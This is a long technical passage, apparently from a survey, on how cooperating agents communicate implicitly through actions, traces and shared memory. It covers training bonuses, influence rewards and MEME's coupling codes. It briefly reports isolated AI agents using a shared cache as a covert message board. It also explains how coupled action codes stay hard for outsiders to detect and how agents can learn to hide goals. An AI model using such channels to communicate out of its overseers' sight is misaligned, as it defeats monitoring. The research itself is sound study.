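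In the experiment, the score rose slightly at low speeds for the pursuers that ran straight at the evader, although they ignored their teammates. In one case they formed a triangle around the evader by accident and held it for 60 steps. Grupen and colleagues call this *phantom coordination*. The score can also be low when pursuers do respond to each other. The hand-written strategy adjusted to teammates at every step, and its score still stayed within 0.15 bits.

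The gap between 0.375 and 0.15 is consistent with the trained pursuers reacting to each other, but the test with hidden teammates is stronger evidence. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* later describes, for other games, a more direct method of altering what an agent's network estimates about its teammate and checking whether the team does worse.

Neither result shows that the pursuers signalled. They all saw the same scene, so none had private information to pass on. Grupen and colleagues noticed that a pursuer sometimes moved away from the evader to keep the formation intact, but this may have helped simply by closing an escape route. To show signalling, they would have to find that a pursuer moves differently when its teammates can't see it. Until someone runs that test, a pursuer's position is best described as a cue that its teammates learned to read.

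### Pointing, guiding and pushing

Agents with private goals have more reason to signal. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) placed agents in a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks. One agent's goal might be for another agent to go to a particular landmark, but the second agent did not know this. All the agents shared the same reward.

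In Mordatch and Abbeel's main experiments, agents that could not see each other learned to communicate with abstract symbols. The two researchers then removed the symbols and varied what the agents could observe about each other.

| What the recipient could observe | What the agent with the goal did |
|---|---|
| The other agent's position and gaze | Looked at the landmark, and the recipient went there |
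| Its position but not its gaze | Went to the landmark itself, to guide the recipient |
| Neither | Pushed the recipient to the landmark |

Pushing is not communication because it moves the recipient to the right place without conveying information. Pointing and guiding work only if the recipient responds to what it sees. The agent received no direct reward for going to the landmark itself, and it used a different method when the recipient could perceive less, so its behaviour is better evidence of signalling than the pursuit study offers. However, the methods seem to have adapted over training under each condition, and the results do not show that a single agent could switch methods when its partner's view changed.

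Like Leonardo's gaze, the pointing is a borderline case of implicit communication.

Mordatch and Abbeel also give only examples of each behaviour and do not report how often it occurred or how well it worked. Elsewhere in the paper, they add a reward for predicting other agents' goals but do not say whether these runs used it. If so, the agents did not learn from the task reward alone. However, the part of the network that processed symbols made these predictions, so the reward may have had no effect without symbols.

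The training method probably made signalling easier to discover. All the agents used the same policy, and Mordatch and Abbeel built a model of the whole world that let them calculate directly how a small change in that policy would affect the team's reward. In the door example, such a calculation could detect the half-point improvement that ordinary trial and error would probably miss.

### Traces left in the environment

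An agent can also inform others through the traces it leaves in its environment. This is called *stigmergy*, and researchers first described it in termites building nests. *Stigmergic optimal transport* (2026) describes the environment as a shared memory that connects the actions of different individuals across space and time. Another agent can read a trace without being there when it was left, but it may not be able to tell who left it or when.

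Shaw, Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *ForMIC*, trained agents to collect food and bring it to a nest, using artificial versions of the scent trails that ants lay. The trails have three parts:

1. **Deposit.** An agent carrying food leaves a trail automatically. Its strength is 0.97ᵏ, where k is the number of steps since the agent collected the food, so an agent that gets lost leaves an increasingly faint trail.
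2. **Reading.** Each agent sees the trails within an 11 × 11 square around it and has to learn what to do with them. If several agents have marked the same cell, only the strongest mark counts.
3. **Decay.** All trails lose 1% of their strength at each step unless an agent renews them.

After an agent has carried food for 40 steps, the mark beside the food source has faded to 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67, while the newest mark starts at 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30. The trail therefore gets stronger towards the food, so another agent can follow it there.

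Decay also lets the group forget food sources that have run out. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) applies the idea to software agents that coordinate through a blockchain. It explains that without decay, an expired task that is still marked as open can keep attracting wasted effort indefinitely.

Foraging agents face the same difficulty as Alice and Bob, because they must navigate well to leave useful trails but need useful trails to do so. Shaw and colleagues found that early trails were so haphazard that agents often learned to ignore them. The researchers therefore began training with ready-made trails from each food source straight to the nest, then gradually replaced these with the agents' own trails between episodes 5,000 and 10,000.

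The table shows how much food other versions collected relative to the full method.

| Version | Relative performance |
|---|---|
| No trails in training or testing | 82.8% |
| Trails, but no ready-made ones to begin with | 75.9% |
| Full training, but trails removed for the test | 65.9% |

Agents that had to interpret haphazard trails did no better than agents with no trails, and perhaps worse, although the difference is within the reported variation. The last row shows how much trained agents relied on the trails, but it overstates the value of the trails because agents that never had them learned to manage without them.

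The agents hardly used the strength of the trails. When Shaw and colleagues gave each mark a random strength, performance stayed the same, which suggests that the agents relied on whether a cell had a trail. A different aid, which stopped loaded agents from walking away from the nest during training, mattered far more than the trails. Without it, performance fell to 6.3%.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Aina and Ha (2025) trained simulated robots to carry pellets through a narrow tunnel, where each robot left fading marks that recorded its recent activity. Eight robots delivered 110 pellets per episode, compared with 35 for robots that learned independently without marks. With three robots, the figures were 102 and 99, so the method helped mainly when the tunnel was crowded.

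Even with the marks, teams of five got stuck until Aina and Ha added robots to the training one at a time. Some robots then learned to stay out of the tunnel. The map of marks also included how crowded the tunnel was, which helped the robots decide when to wait. The comparison with independent learners therefore measures the effect of the whole method and does not show how much the marks contributed.

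In both studies, the software left traces automatically, so the agents learned to read them but not to leave them. The agents also did not learn from shared success alone. Shaw and colleagues rewarded each agent individually, while Aina and Ha also rewarded robots for moving towards their destination and penalised collisions.

### Language models that find each other's notes

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use traces that nobody has told them about. Each run had four agents with short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for notes. The prompts described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and did not mention other agents.

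Two of the agents each had half of a problem. In one run, the first could work out that C_A was 39 and the second that C_B was 34, and both had to report the product. Each saved its number in the shared store under the name used in the task, checked the store again, found the other number and submitted 1,326.

When the researchers gave each agent a private store and changed nothing else, the number of runs in which both agents succeeded fell from 49 of 50 to zero. In a second version of the experiment, which another researcher built independently, it fell from 47 to zero.

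In the original experiment, GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 agents in 2 of 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview agents in none. This difference depended mainly on whether the agents saved anything. In 493 of the 501 runs where an entry from another agent was visible, at least one agent read such an entry.

Reads also depended heavily on one sentence in the prompt, which told agents to check the workspace again before submitting. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's reads fell from 50 runs to 1. Its agents looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, and did not check it again.

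The experiment did not train the models, so these results describe how existing models behave. Abrahamsson and colleagues also did not measure whether an agent wrote an entry for someone else to find, so the results do not show that any agent meant to inform another. An agent that believes the store is private has good reason to save a result for its own use, which makes the entry a cue. Some reads were accidents, as when two agents with unrelated problems saved their answers under the same name.

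Agents can turn a medium like this into an explicit channel once they realise other agents are present. An incident in July 2026 motivated the research. Supposedly isolated agents in OpenAI's test environments had used a shared software cache as a message board.

### Conditions that favour emergence

The evidence most clearly shows that agents must be able to observe each other or each other's traces. Hiding teammates made the pursuers fail sooner, and separating the stores ended joint success. In Mordatch and Abbeel's environment, agents changed how they communicated depending on what the recipient could see.

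Agents also need a reason to pay attention to each other. The pursuers that couldn't see their teammates managed with fixed roles until they became too slow, so agents may not need signals if a plan made in advance works well enough. They have a stronger reason when one agent knows something another doesn't. In the experiments where Mordatch and Abbeel's agents could use symbols, they developed none for landmarks when there was only one, because the recipient already knew where to go.

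An agent must also be able to change its behaviour without losing much reward. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) shows mathematically that an agent can face a trade-off between how much its actions communicate and how well it does its own task. The trade-off disappears when several actions are equally good, as with the table carrier's two equally short routes. The experiments here did not vary this freedom separately, so its importance for the emergence of signals is an inference from the theory.

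Finally, something has to make behaviour informative before other agents have learned to read it. The pursuers first practised chasing alone, the foragers started with trails that the researchers had drawn, and the language models could already interpret a labelled number. Such help makes learning possible, but it can also supply part of the signal's meaning. The foragers learned from the researchers' trails that trails lead to food, so their success is weaker evidence that shared meanings can emerge from reward alone.

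## Training rewards that make actions informative

In the example with two doors, Alice gains nothing by standing beside the prize as long as Bob ignores her, so the two of them may never learn to signal. A designer can help by adding a bonus during training:

training reward = task reward + weight × bonus

The weight on the bonus determines how much task performance Alice will give up to earn it. Researchers have based such bonuses on how accurate the partner's belief becomes, how strongly an agent's actions depend on its goal, and how much those actions change what the partner does.

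### Rewarding a more accurate belief

*Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2020) presents policy belief learning, a method that trains two neural networks. The belief network estimates a partner's private information from the public history and the partner's past actions. The policy network uses that estimate, the agent's own private information and what everyone can see to choose an action.

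A belief network becomes outdated whenever the policy it interprets changes, so the method trains the two in turn:

1. Train a first policy that ignores the partner.
2. Let copies of the agent play together, and record their actions and private information.
3. Train the belief network to predict the private information from the actions.
4. Keep the belief network fixed and train the policy, with the bonus.
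5. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

Suppose Alice's private information is x. After her action, Bob's belief network gives the truth a probability b_new(x), and the highest probability it gave before was b_best(x). Tian and colleagues write the bonus as a difference between two KL divergences, which in this case comes to

bonus = log₂ b_new(x) − log₂ b_best(x)

If Alice raises the probability Bob assigns to the truth from 25% to 50%, she earns 1 bit. She earns nothing more for an action that leaves it at 50%. If she then misleads him and it falls back to 25%, she loses 1 bit, and she can't earn it back just by correcting the mistake.

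The training software needs both Bob's belief network and Alice's private information to calculate this bonus. In the two-step card game used to test BAD, the method scored close to the maximum, about as well as BAD and much better than an ordinary policy-gradient learner. The game is a fairly weak test, since Hu and Foerster's independent learners also matched BAD on it.

### Learning to bid in bridge

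Contract bridge is much harder. Two partners bid in turn to settle on a contract, which names a trump suit, or no trumps, and the number of tricks they must win. Each bid must be higher than the last, so a bid that describes a player's hand also leaves fewer bids available. Tian and colleagues simplified the game by making the opposing pair always pass, and estimated each contract's result without having agents play out the cards.

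They tested the agents on 30,000 unseen deals and compared the full method with versions that lacked one part.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Player that bids without considering its partner | Learned faster at first but soon stopped improving; the full method overtook it after about 400 learning iterations |
| No bonus for informing | Learned faster than the full method at first and more slowly later |
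| Belief network trained only once | Did worse than the full method with the same number of updates |
| Players remember only the latest bid | Did worse, with an average score of 0.065 on the normalised scale |

The second row is the direct test of the bonus. It suggests that learning to inform a partner takes time and pays off later.

The agents learned to open the bidding in their strongest suit. Bridge players measure strength in high-card points, with 4 for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. An average hand has 10 points, or 2.5 per suit. The table compares the opener's actual points with what the partner's belief network estimated after the bid.

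| Opening bid | Points in the suit named | Partner's estimate | Points in the whole hand | Partner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | – | – | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| One club | 4.8 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| One spade | 4.5 | 4.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Three no trumps | – | – | 18.3 | 18.5 |
| Four clubs | 6.6 | 6.2 | 16.5 | 16.0 |

The estimates were accurate on average, but their accuracy for individual hands is unknown from this result. The partners also acted on what they learned. In one deal, South bid four spades with only three spades after North showed some strength in the suit.

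Other parts of the training besides the bonus shaped what these bids meant. All versions started from a policy trained to predict how each contract would score, and that policy probably already favoured bidding a strong suit. The researchers also penalised a pair heavily for passing when it could have scored well, because agents otherwise learned to pass with all but the best hands.

The results also don't show that policy belief learning bids better than earlier programs. The strongest earlier program used a hand-written rule to choose the final contract and did significantly worse without it. Tian and colleagues say they could have added such rules to reach state-of-the-art performance, but they wanted to test a general method.

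### A guide that imitates the listener's goal

In a second task, a Guide knows which of three landmarks a Listener should go to. Both are rewarded for how close the Listener gets to that landmark, so the Guide's own position affects the reward only by informing the Listener. Here the Guide has no access to the Listener's belief network and uses its own instead.

With the bonus, the Guide moved towards the right landmark and the Listener followed. Without it, the Listener ignored the Guide and went to the middle of the three landmarks, a sensible place to wait if you don't know which is correct. A trained Guide could also work with a Listener that had no belief network.

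However, the belief networks had been trained on a naive agent that pursued its own landmark, so they already associated approaching a landmark with having it as a goal. The Guide only had to behave like an agent with the Listener's goal. The researchers had thus supplied part of the actions' meaning, as with the ready-made trails in the foraging experiment.

The main danger with this bonus is that Alice may learn actions that inform the belief network she trained with but confuse a partner who interprets them differently. Tian and colleagues left this problem to future work. The bonus can also reward information of little use. In bridge, it treated each of the 52 cards separately and gave them equal weight, so Alice could earn as large a bonus by revealing a low card as by revealing an ace.

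### Rewarding actions that depend on the goal

A designer may not have access to Bob, or a model of him, while training Alice. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, therefore train her alone and reward her according to how much her behaviour reveals about her goal:

objective = expected task reward + β × I

With a positive β, Alice learns to reveal her goal, and with a negative one she learns to hide it. The quantity I can be the mutual information between her goal G and her action A in a given state S:

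I(A; G | S) = average of KL(π_g(a | s) ‖ π₀(a | s))

π_g is her policy for goal g, and π₀ is the average of her policies over all goals. If there are two equally likely goals, and she goes left 90% of the time for one and right 90% of the time for the other, the divergence is 0.53 bits, the same as for the table carrier's drift. If she goes straight ahead for both goals, the divergence is zero.

Sometimes Bob can see where Alice is but not what action she takes, such as the forces a robot applies to its joints. Strouse and colleagues then use the mutual information between goal and state:

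I(S; G) = average of log₂[p(s | g) / p(s)]

This requires the training software to track how often she visits each state under each goal. Both versions also require a list of possible goals and their probabilities.

The researchers tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with a possible goal in each top corner. Agents trained to reveal the goal usually moved towards the correct side on their first move. Agents trained to hide it went straight up to the top row before turning towards it, still taking the shortest possible route.

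Strouse and colleagues then fixed Alice's policy and trained Bob to infer the goal by watching her. They trained ten Bobs for each of five Alices in each condition, and reported only the best Bob's results for each Alice. These Bobs took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it. When Alice had no bonus, their times were in between but closer to those with the revealing Alice, so most of the 30% difference came from Alice hiding the goal.

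In another game, Alice could take a longer route to fetch a master key that did not reveal which door she was going to. Agents trained to hide their goal did this in about half of the starting conditions, and Bob then reached the door before Alice, or at the same time as her, much less often. So the method can make an agent give up task reward to control what it reveals. But neither experiment tested whether Alice would accept a loss to *reveal* a goal, which matters more for cooperation.

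This bonus measures what an ideal observer could learn, and Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that Bob may be unable to decode that information. The bonus can also reward the same information repeatedly. With two equally likely goals, an Alice who always goes left for one and right for the other receives 1 bit at every step, even though her first step reveals the goal to Bob. If β were large enough, she could in principle get more total reward by delaying her arrival and continuing to signal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines a measure that avoids this double counting by using the mutual information between the goal and the whole trajectory, which can never exceed the initial uncertainty about the goal.

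The weight also matters in related methods. In *The Mirror Agent Model*, a stronger penalty for actions typical of other goals made the agent's paths skew further away from areas those goals would reward.

### Rewarding influence on other agents

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for changing what others do. After Alice takes action a, the training software compares Bob's policy with what it would have been on average over the actions she might have taken:

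influence = KL(p(b | a, s) ‖ Σ_a′ p(a′ | s) p(b | a′, s))

Here b is Bob's action and s is what he can see. Suppose Alice is equally likely to move or stand still. Bob goes north 80% of the time when she moves and 20% of the time when she doesn't. On average he goes north half the time, so either of her actions earns her 1 − H(0.8) ≈ 0.28 bits, compared with zero if he ignored her.

This reward, averaged over Alice's actions, equals the mutual information between her action and Bob's. The comparison keeps the situation fixed, so it does not count correlations that arise only because both agents react to the same thing, as the pursuers did to the evader.

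The basic version needs direct access to Bob's policy, and Alice has to act before him. In another version, each agent learns to predict what the others will do and uses those predictions to calculate its influence on them. To limit errors, each agent earns the reward only for influencing agents it can see, which may encourage it to stay close to them.

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games with five agents, each rewarded for the apples it collected itself. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if agents spend time cleaning a river. In *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. The group does best if agents resist the temptation to leave the cleaning to others or to take too many apples. The table gives the total reward of all five agents.

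| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalised unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, with access to others' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through explicit messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three influence methods did better than task reward alone, but each beat the earlier method in only one of the two games. Agents in the earlier method had the advantage of seeing each other's rewards. Letting agents condition on each other's actions also improved on ordinary training, and adding the influence reward improved the results further.

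### The agent that signalled apples

In a recorded game of *Cleanup*, one agent received the influence reward. It moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, while the others kept wandering as they waited for apples to grow. When it set off towards something outside another agent's view, the other agent could infer that there was an apple there. An agent cleaning the river could not see the orchard, but it could infer that no apples had grown when it saw that the rewarded agent was not heading there.

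Jaques and colleagues describe this as a binary code for whether apples are present. Standing still was essential to the code, because an agent that wandered all the time would reveal little by moving. By the earlier definition, this is better evidence of a signal than the pursuers' positions were, because training directly rewarded the agent for affecting observers.

The evidence is still limited. Jaques and colleagues found the behaviour by examining games played by high-scoring agents. They report a similar effect in *Harvest*, but do not say how often either occurred or how much it contributed to the score. In *Cleanup*, the best training settings for the basic method also rewarded the agents being influenced. If the recorded agents were trained with those settings, the influenced agents had a reason to respond to the signal besides finding apples.

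### When the bonuses disagree

The two-door game shows the difference between the bonuses most clearly. The prize is equally likely to be behind either door, and Bob sees where Alice is standing before he chooses. The table shows the average bonus in bits. Bob knows Alice's policy in every row except the last, where he is 90% sure that she is standing by the prize.

| Where Alice stands | What Bob does | Belief bonus | Goal bonus | Influence bonus | Wins |
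|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the prize | Follows her | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| By a random door | Follows her | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| By the prize | Chooses at random | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| By the empty door | Follows her | −2.3 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

In the second row, Alice completely determines what Bob does without telling him anything about the prize. Bob has no reason to stop following her, because a random door is as good as any other. The third row can occur early in training, if Bob's belief network has learned what her position means but his policy does not use it yet. In that case, the influence bonus does not help the pair start to coordinate. In the last row, only the belief bonus penalises Alice for misleading Bob.

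An experiment by Jaques and colleagues shows that one agent can influence another without giving it information. One agent was trapped in a box, and another could either release it or collect apples. The second agent never opened the box with ordinary training, but it did so in 88% of runs with the influence reward, and its influence score rose sharply when it opened the box. The released agent behaved differently because it could now move, so the score would have risen even if that agent had already known everything the other agent knew.

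Opening the box helped the trapped agent, but blocking its path could also count as influence. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be uncooperative. They argue that this is less of a problem with explicit messages, because a listener that cares only about its own reward can ignore useless ones. An agent cannot ignore physical actions in the same way, because a closed door still blocks its path. Tian and colleagues similarly argue that rewarding mutual information between agents' actions is not enough to ensure implicit communication.

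### Newer influence rewards

Several later methods try to make influence more useful. *PIMAEX* (2025) adds a term that multiplies one agent's influence on another by the second agent's reward, so an agent can lose reward by influencing another that then does badly. *MAGIC* (2026) argues that earlier influence rewards mainly capture correlations or immediate reactions, and that even a single-step causal version does not distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones. It measures influence over several steps and accounts for whether the effects benefit the task.

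Other methods reward changes to the environment. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) directs agents to influence important parts of the environment's state. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action with the available alternatives, as Jaques and colleagues do, but measures its effect on parts of the environment that respond directly to the agent.

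Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, consider how much control an agent has over its own future. In a simulation of two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, one could help the other swing upright by acting to increase the other's control. This measure distinguishes help from mere influence, but an agent can increase another's control without conveying private information. Like the newer influence rewards, the measure would not show whether the trapped agent had learned anything from the opening of the box.

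*Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) gives agents a reason to respond to each other by rewarding them both for influencing others and for being influenced. Each agent calculates this reward from its own actions and observations. Two simulated agents move around a circle and feel a signal when they cross each other, a fixed object or the other's "shadow". A reward for curiosity alone did not make them prefer each other's company, but rewards for mutual responsiveness did. These rewards also helped them cooperate in tasks where only one agent was rewarded for what the other did.

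### Newer rewards for accurate beliefs

*Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (Enriquez Fernandez and Bird, 2026) applies a belief bonus to a simulated aircraft that must stay near a target. An observer sees only the aircraft's steering commands and must infer its position and velocity from them. Flying in a steady circle around the target may be very good for the task, but the steering command is then constant, so the observer cannot tell where on the circle the aircraft is.

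The researchers add a second term to the task reward:

bonus = exp(−weighted squared estimation error / R²) × Δt

where R sets how quickly the bonus falls as the error grows, and Δt is the length of a time step. This pays for accuracy at every step instead of only for improvements, which makes sense because the aircraft's position keeps changing. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird report that the observer's estimates improved with minimal loss of task performance. The observer has to know the aircraft's dynamics and control policy in advance, and the study did not test whether a second aircraft could coordinate using the estimates.

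*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies a similar reward to explicit messages between language models. An agent earns it by sharing evidence that raises its teammates' probability of the correct answer, but gets nothing for repeating the evidence or passing on a false report. It can also earn a reward by asking a useful question. If a truthful reply would raise the probability of the correct answer from one quarter to one half for each of two teammates, the question has a potential value of 2 bits. Unlike the bridge bonus, this method rewards private information only if it helps the team choose correctly.

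## The cost of encoding information in actions

A training bonus makes an agent give up some task reward to inform its partner, but it does not show how much the agent has to give up. Sokota and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a small game. A sender privately receives one of two equally likely messages, then takes one of three actions, worth 4, 3 or 0 points. A receiver sees the action and guesses the message, and a correct guess earns the team z extra points.

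If the sender ignores the message and always takes action 1, the receiver is right half the time and the team averages 4 + z/2. If the sender takes action 1 for the first message and action 2 for the second, the receiver is always right and the team averages 3.5 + z. The signalling cost is half a point, so the code pays once z exceeds 1. Compromises don't help. If the sender takes action 2 for only a fraction q of second messages, the average is

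4 − q/2 + z(1 + q)/2

This rises with q when z is above 1 and falls with q when z is below 1, so the sender should use the code every time or not at all.

With z = 10, the code earns 13.5 points and ignoring the message earns 9, but two agents that learn separately can easily get stuck at 9. Action 1 has the best immediate reward, so the sender may learn to take it every time. The receiver then has no reason to look at the action. If the sender now tries action 2 for the second message, it loses a point, and this is worthwhile only if

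z × [P(guess second | action 2) − P(guess second | action 1)] > 1

The receiver's guesses must therefore already differ by more than 10 percentage points between the two actions, whereas in the game with two doors Alice gained from signalling as soon as Bob responded at all. Game theorists call the outcome in the present game a *babbling equilibrium*. Its shortfall, (z − 1)/2, grows without limit as the message becomes more important.

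### Markov coding games

Sokota and colleagues generalise this to the *Markov coding game*, of which the Pong task described earlier is an example. The message M comes from a known distribution, and the sender's task is a Markov decision process, the single-agent relative of the Dec-POMDP in which the agent sees the whole state. If M̂ is the receiver's guess, the two of them maximise

E[task reward + z × 1[M̂ = M]]

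The game becomes cheap talk if no action affects the task reward, and data compression if each symbol lowers the reward by one point until the sender stops. The aim in data compression is to encode messages as briefly as possible on average.

Unlike the obstacle in the hall, the message doesn't affect how the task should be done, so the receiver can learn it only from the code. This makes it easier to see how much using the code reduces task performance.

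Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly in these games because it estimates an action's value from what follows it. An action's value as a signal also depends on what the sender would have done if it had a different message to send, as with the Hanabi hints in BAD.

### Using randomness to carry the message

Sokota and colleagues' algorithm, MEME, separates learning the task from building the code. It first trains a policy for the task alone, with a reward for staying unpredictable:

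maximise E[Σ (reward + α × H(action | state))]

In *maximum entropy reinforcement learning*, the *temperature* α sets how much task reward the policy trades for randomness. The objective doesn't include the message, but when the policy allows several reasonable actions, the agent can encode a message in its choice among them.

During play, MEME replaces the random choice with one that depends on the message. It does this with a *coupling*, a table of joint probabilities whose rows add up to the message probabilities and whose columns add up to the action probabilities. Many tables have the same totals. The information an action carries about the message is

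I(M; A) = H(M) + H(A) − H(M, A)

The totals fix the first two terms, so the most informative table is the one with the lowest joint entropy, the *minimum entropy coupling*.

Suppose the trained policy for the three-action game takes action 1 with probability 0.7 and action 2 with probability 0.3. (A real maximum entropy policy would also take action 3 about 2% of the time.) The best coupling is:

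| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second message | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

The sender always takes action 1 for the first message. For the second, it takes action 2 with probability 0.6 and action 1 otherwise. A receiver who sees action 2 knows the message was the second, and one who sees action 1 should guess the first message. The receiver is right with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The action carries 1 + 0.881 − 1.485 ≈ 0.40 bits, and the average task reward is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7. Choosing actions at random with the same frequencies, regardless of the message, would earn the same reward but tell the receiver nothing.

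In a longer task, MEME updates the probability of each message after every action and couples the new probabilities with the policy's next choice. The receiver repeats the calculation on the record of play and guesses the most probable message. Like BAD, MEME works only if both sides have the same policy and coupling procedure.

### What the guarantees cover

Sokota and colleagues prove that, averaged over messages, the sender takes each action in each state as often as the trained policy would, so the average task return is unchanged. They also prove that each step conveys as much information as possible without changing those frequencies.

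"Unchanged" means unchanged from the randomised policy, which may already be worse than the best policy. In the example, training had already reduced the score by 0.3 points before there was any message to encode.

The guarantee also holds only on average over messages. Sending the first message earns 4 points, while sending the second earns only 3.4. If the second message were sent 80% of the time instead of half, the same table would average about 3.5 points. As long as messages arrive with the assumed frequencies, an outsider who doesn't know the message sees the usual mix of actions, which makes this kind of signal hard to detect.

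Maximising information one step at a time does not always produce the best code for the whole task, and MEME misses the best code in the small game. A maximum entropy policy spreads its choices over all the actions, including useless ones. Perfect transmission requires a temperature high enough to reduce the probability of action 1 to 50%. The policy then gives action 2 a probability of 36% and action 3 a probability of 14%, and averages 3.09 points, compared with 3.5 for the simple code.

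MEME also continues to lose reward to randomness after the receiver knows the message. If the sender in the worked example chooses twice, the second choice raises the receiver's accuracy to 99%, and the two choices together earn 7.4 points. A sender who used the simple code once and then took action 1 would earn 7.5 points with perfect accuracy. Human leaders in the reaching experiments reduced their exaggeration once the follower was certain, but MEME's fixed policy does not adjust in this way.

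The argument for MEME is that it scales to large sets of messages, for which comparing all possible codes is infeasible. Finding an exact minimum entropy coupling is also intractable in general, but fast approximations come within one bit of the minimum, and a newer analysis of one of them lowers this bound to about 0.53 bits. These bounds guarantee little in a task with two actions, where a single action can carry at most one bit, so the practical case for MEME depends on experiments.

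### Messages in a grid, a balancing pole and Pong

The first test used a 4 × 4 grid. The sender had to get from one corner to the opposite one within eight steps, and the receiver read the message from the sender's route. There are 20 shortest routes, so the sender must also use detours if there are more than 20 possible messages.

Sokota and colleagues compared MEME with an ordinary reinforcement-learning sender, loosely modelled on the bonuses for informative actions, and paired that sender with a receiver that decoded perfectly. Both methods did very well with 8 and 32 messages. With 128 messages, the ordinary sender conveyed the message only slightly more than half the time, while MEME remained optimal or nearly so. Since the receiver was perfect, the weakness must have been in how the sender learned its code.

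The other tests used Pong and Cartpole, in which the player keeps a pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. The messages were black-and-white images, 16 × 16 pixels for Cartpole and 22 × 22 for Pong. Cartpole therefore had more than 10⁷⁷ possible messages and Pong more than 10¹⁴⁵, all equally likely. MEME treated each image as a set of separate blocks and, at each step, coupled the action with the block the receiver was least sure of. The guarantee about task return still holds with this method, but the one about information does not.

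At suitable temperatures, the sender transmitted the images without error and still got the maximum return in both games. However, many moves in these games can be used as signals with almost no loss of return. For example, a pole that is nearly upright can usually be pushed either way and still be kept up. The results show how much information such a task can carry, but they are weaker evidence of how well MEME balances communication and return when every informative move substantially reduces the return.

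Sokota and colleagues also added *actuator noise*, which sometimes replaced the sender's action with a random one. The receiver saw only the action that took place.

| Noise | Cartpole | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Perfect image, maximum return | Perfect image, maximum return |
| 5% of actions | Maximum return, barely visible errors in the image | Perfect image, about 80% of games won |
| 50% of actions | Poor play, unclear image | Poor play, unclear image |

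Sokota and colleagues infer that a random move does more damage in Pong, but that Pong has more room for information.

Splitting a message into independent blocks suits random pixels better than text, where each word depends on the ones before it. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota et al., 2024) removes the need for independent blocks by arranging the possible messages in a tree, where messages that begin the same way share a branch. Each action helps to settle the most uncertain branching point, and the method can back up if it has followed the wrong branch.

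They tested the new method in Cartpole and Pong with messages written by the language model GPT-2. They compared it with the older method, which treated all words as equally likely. Both kept perfect game scores, but the new method produced fewer decoding errors. It benefits from using the probability of each message, since a predictable sentence needs fewer bits than a random string of the same length.

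### The most that two players can achieve

MEME is one algorithm, but for one simple game, the best result that any strategy could achieve is known. *Online Matching Pennies* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2003) introduced the game, and *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Gossner, Hernández and Neyman, 2006) later presented the general theory.

Alice and Bob each guess the result of a coin toss, over and over, and score a point when both are right. Alice, the forecaster, knows all the future tosses. Bob knows only the past tosses and guesses. They can agree on a strategy beforehand, but once the game starts, Alice can inform Bob only through her guesses. If she is always right, he learns nothing about future tosses and they win half the time.

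In a simple code, Alice uses each odd round to announce the next result instead of the current one, and Bob repeats it in the following round. They win every even round and, by luck, a quarter of the odd ones, which is 62.5% of all rounds.

Finch (2014), in *Online Matching Coins*, describes a better code with blocks of three rounds. Bob knows in advance which result is more common in the coming block and guesses it three times. Three-quarters of the time, the block contains one exception, so he is bound to lose that round. Alice therefore uses her guess in that round to tell him the majority for the next block, which costs nothing. If all three results are the same, she has to risk a round that they would otherwise have won. The success rate is

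¾ × ⅔ + ¼ × ½(⅔ + 1) = 17/24 ≈ 0.708

### Deriving the limit

Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, give a short proof of the limit for games of this kind. Write X for the result of a toss, A for Alice's guess and B for Bob's. Over n rounds, the results contain n × H(X) bits. Alice's guesses follow from the results under a fixed strategy, so they add no further uncertainty:

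n H(X) = H(all results and all of Alice's guesses)

The right-hand side is the sum, over rounds, of the uncertainty about the current pair (X, A) given everything earlier. Bob's guess follows from Alice's earlier guesses, so it can be added to what is known without changing anything. Forgetting the rest of the past can only increase the uncertainty. Averaged over the rounds, this gives

H(X) ≤ H(X, A | B)

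or, after rearranging,

I(X; B) ≤ H(A | X, B)

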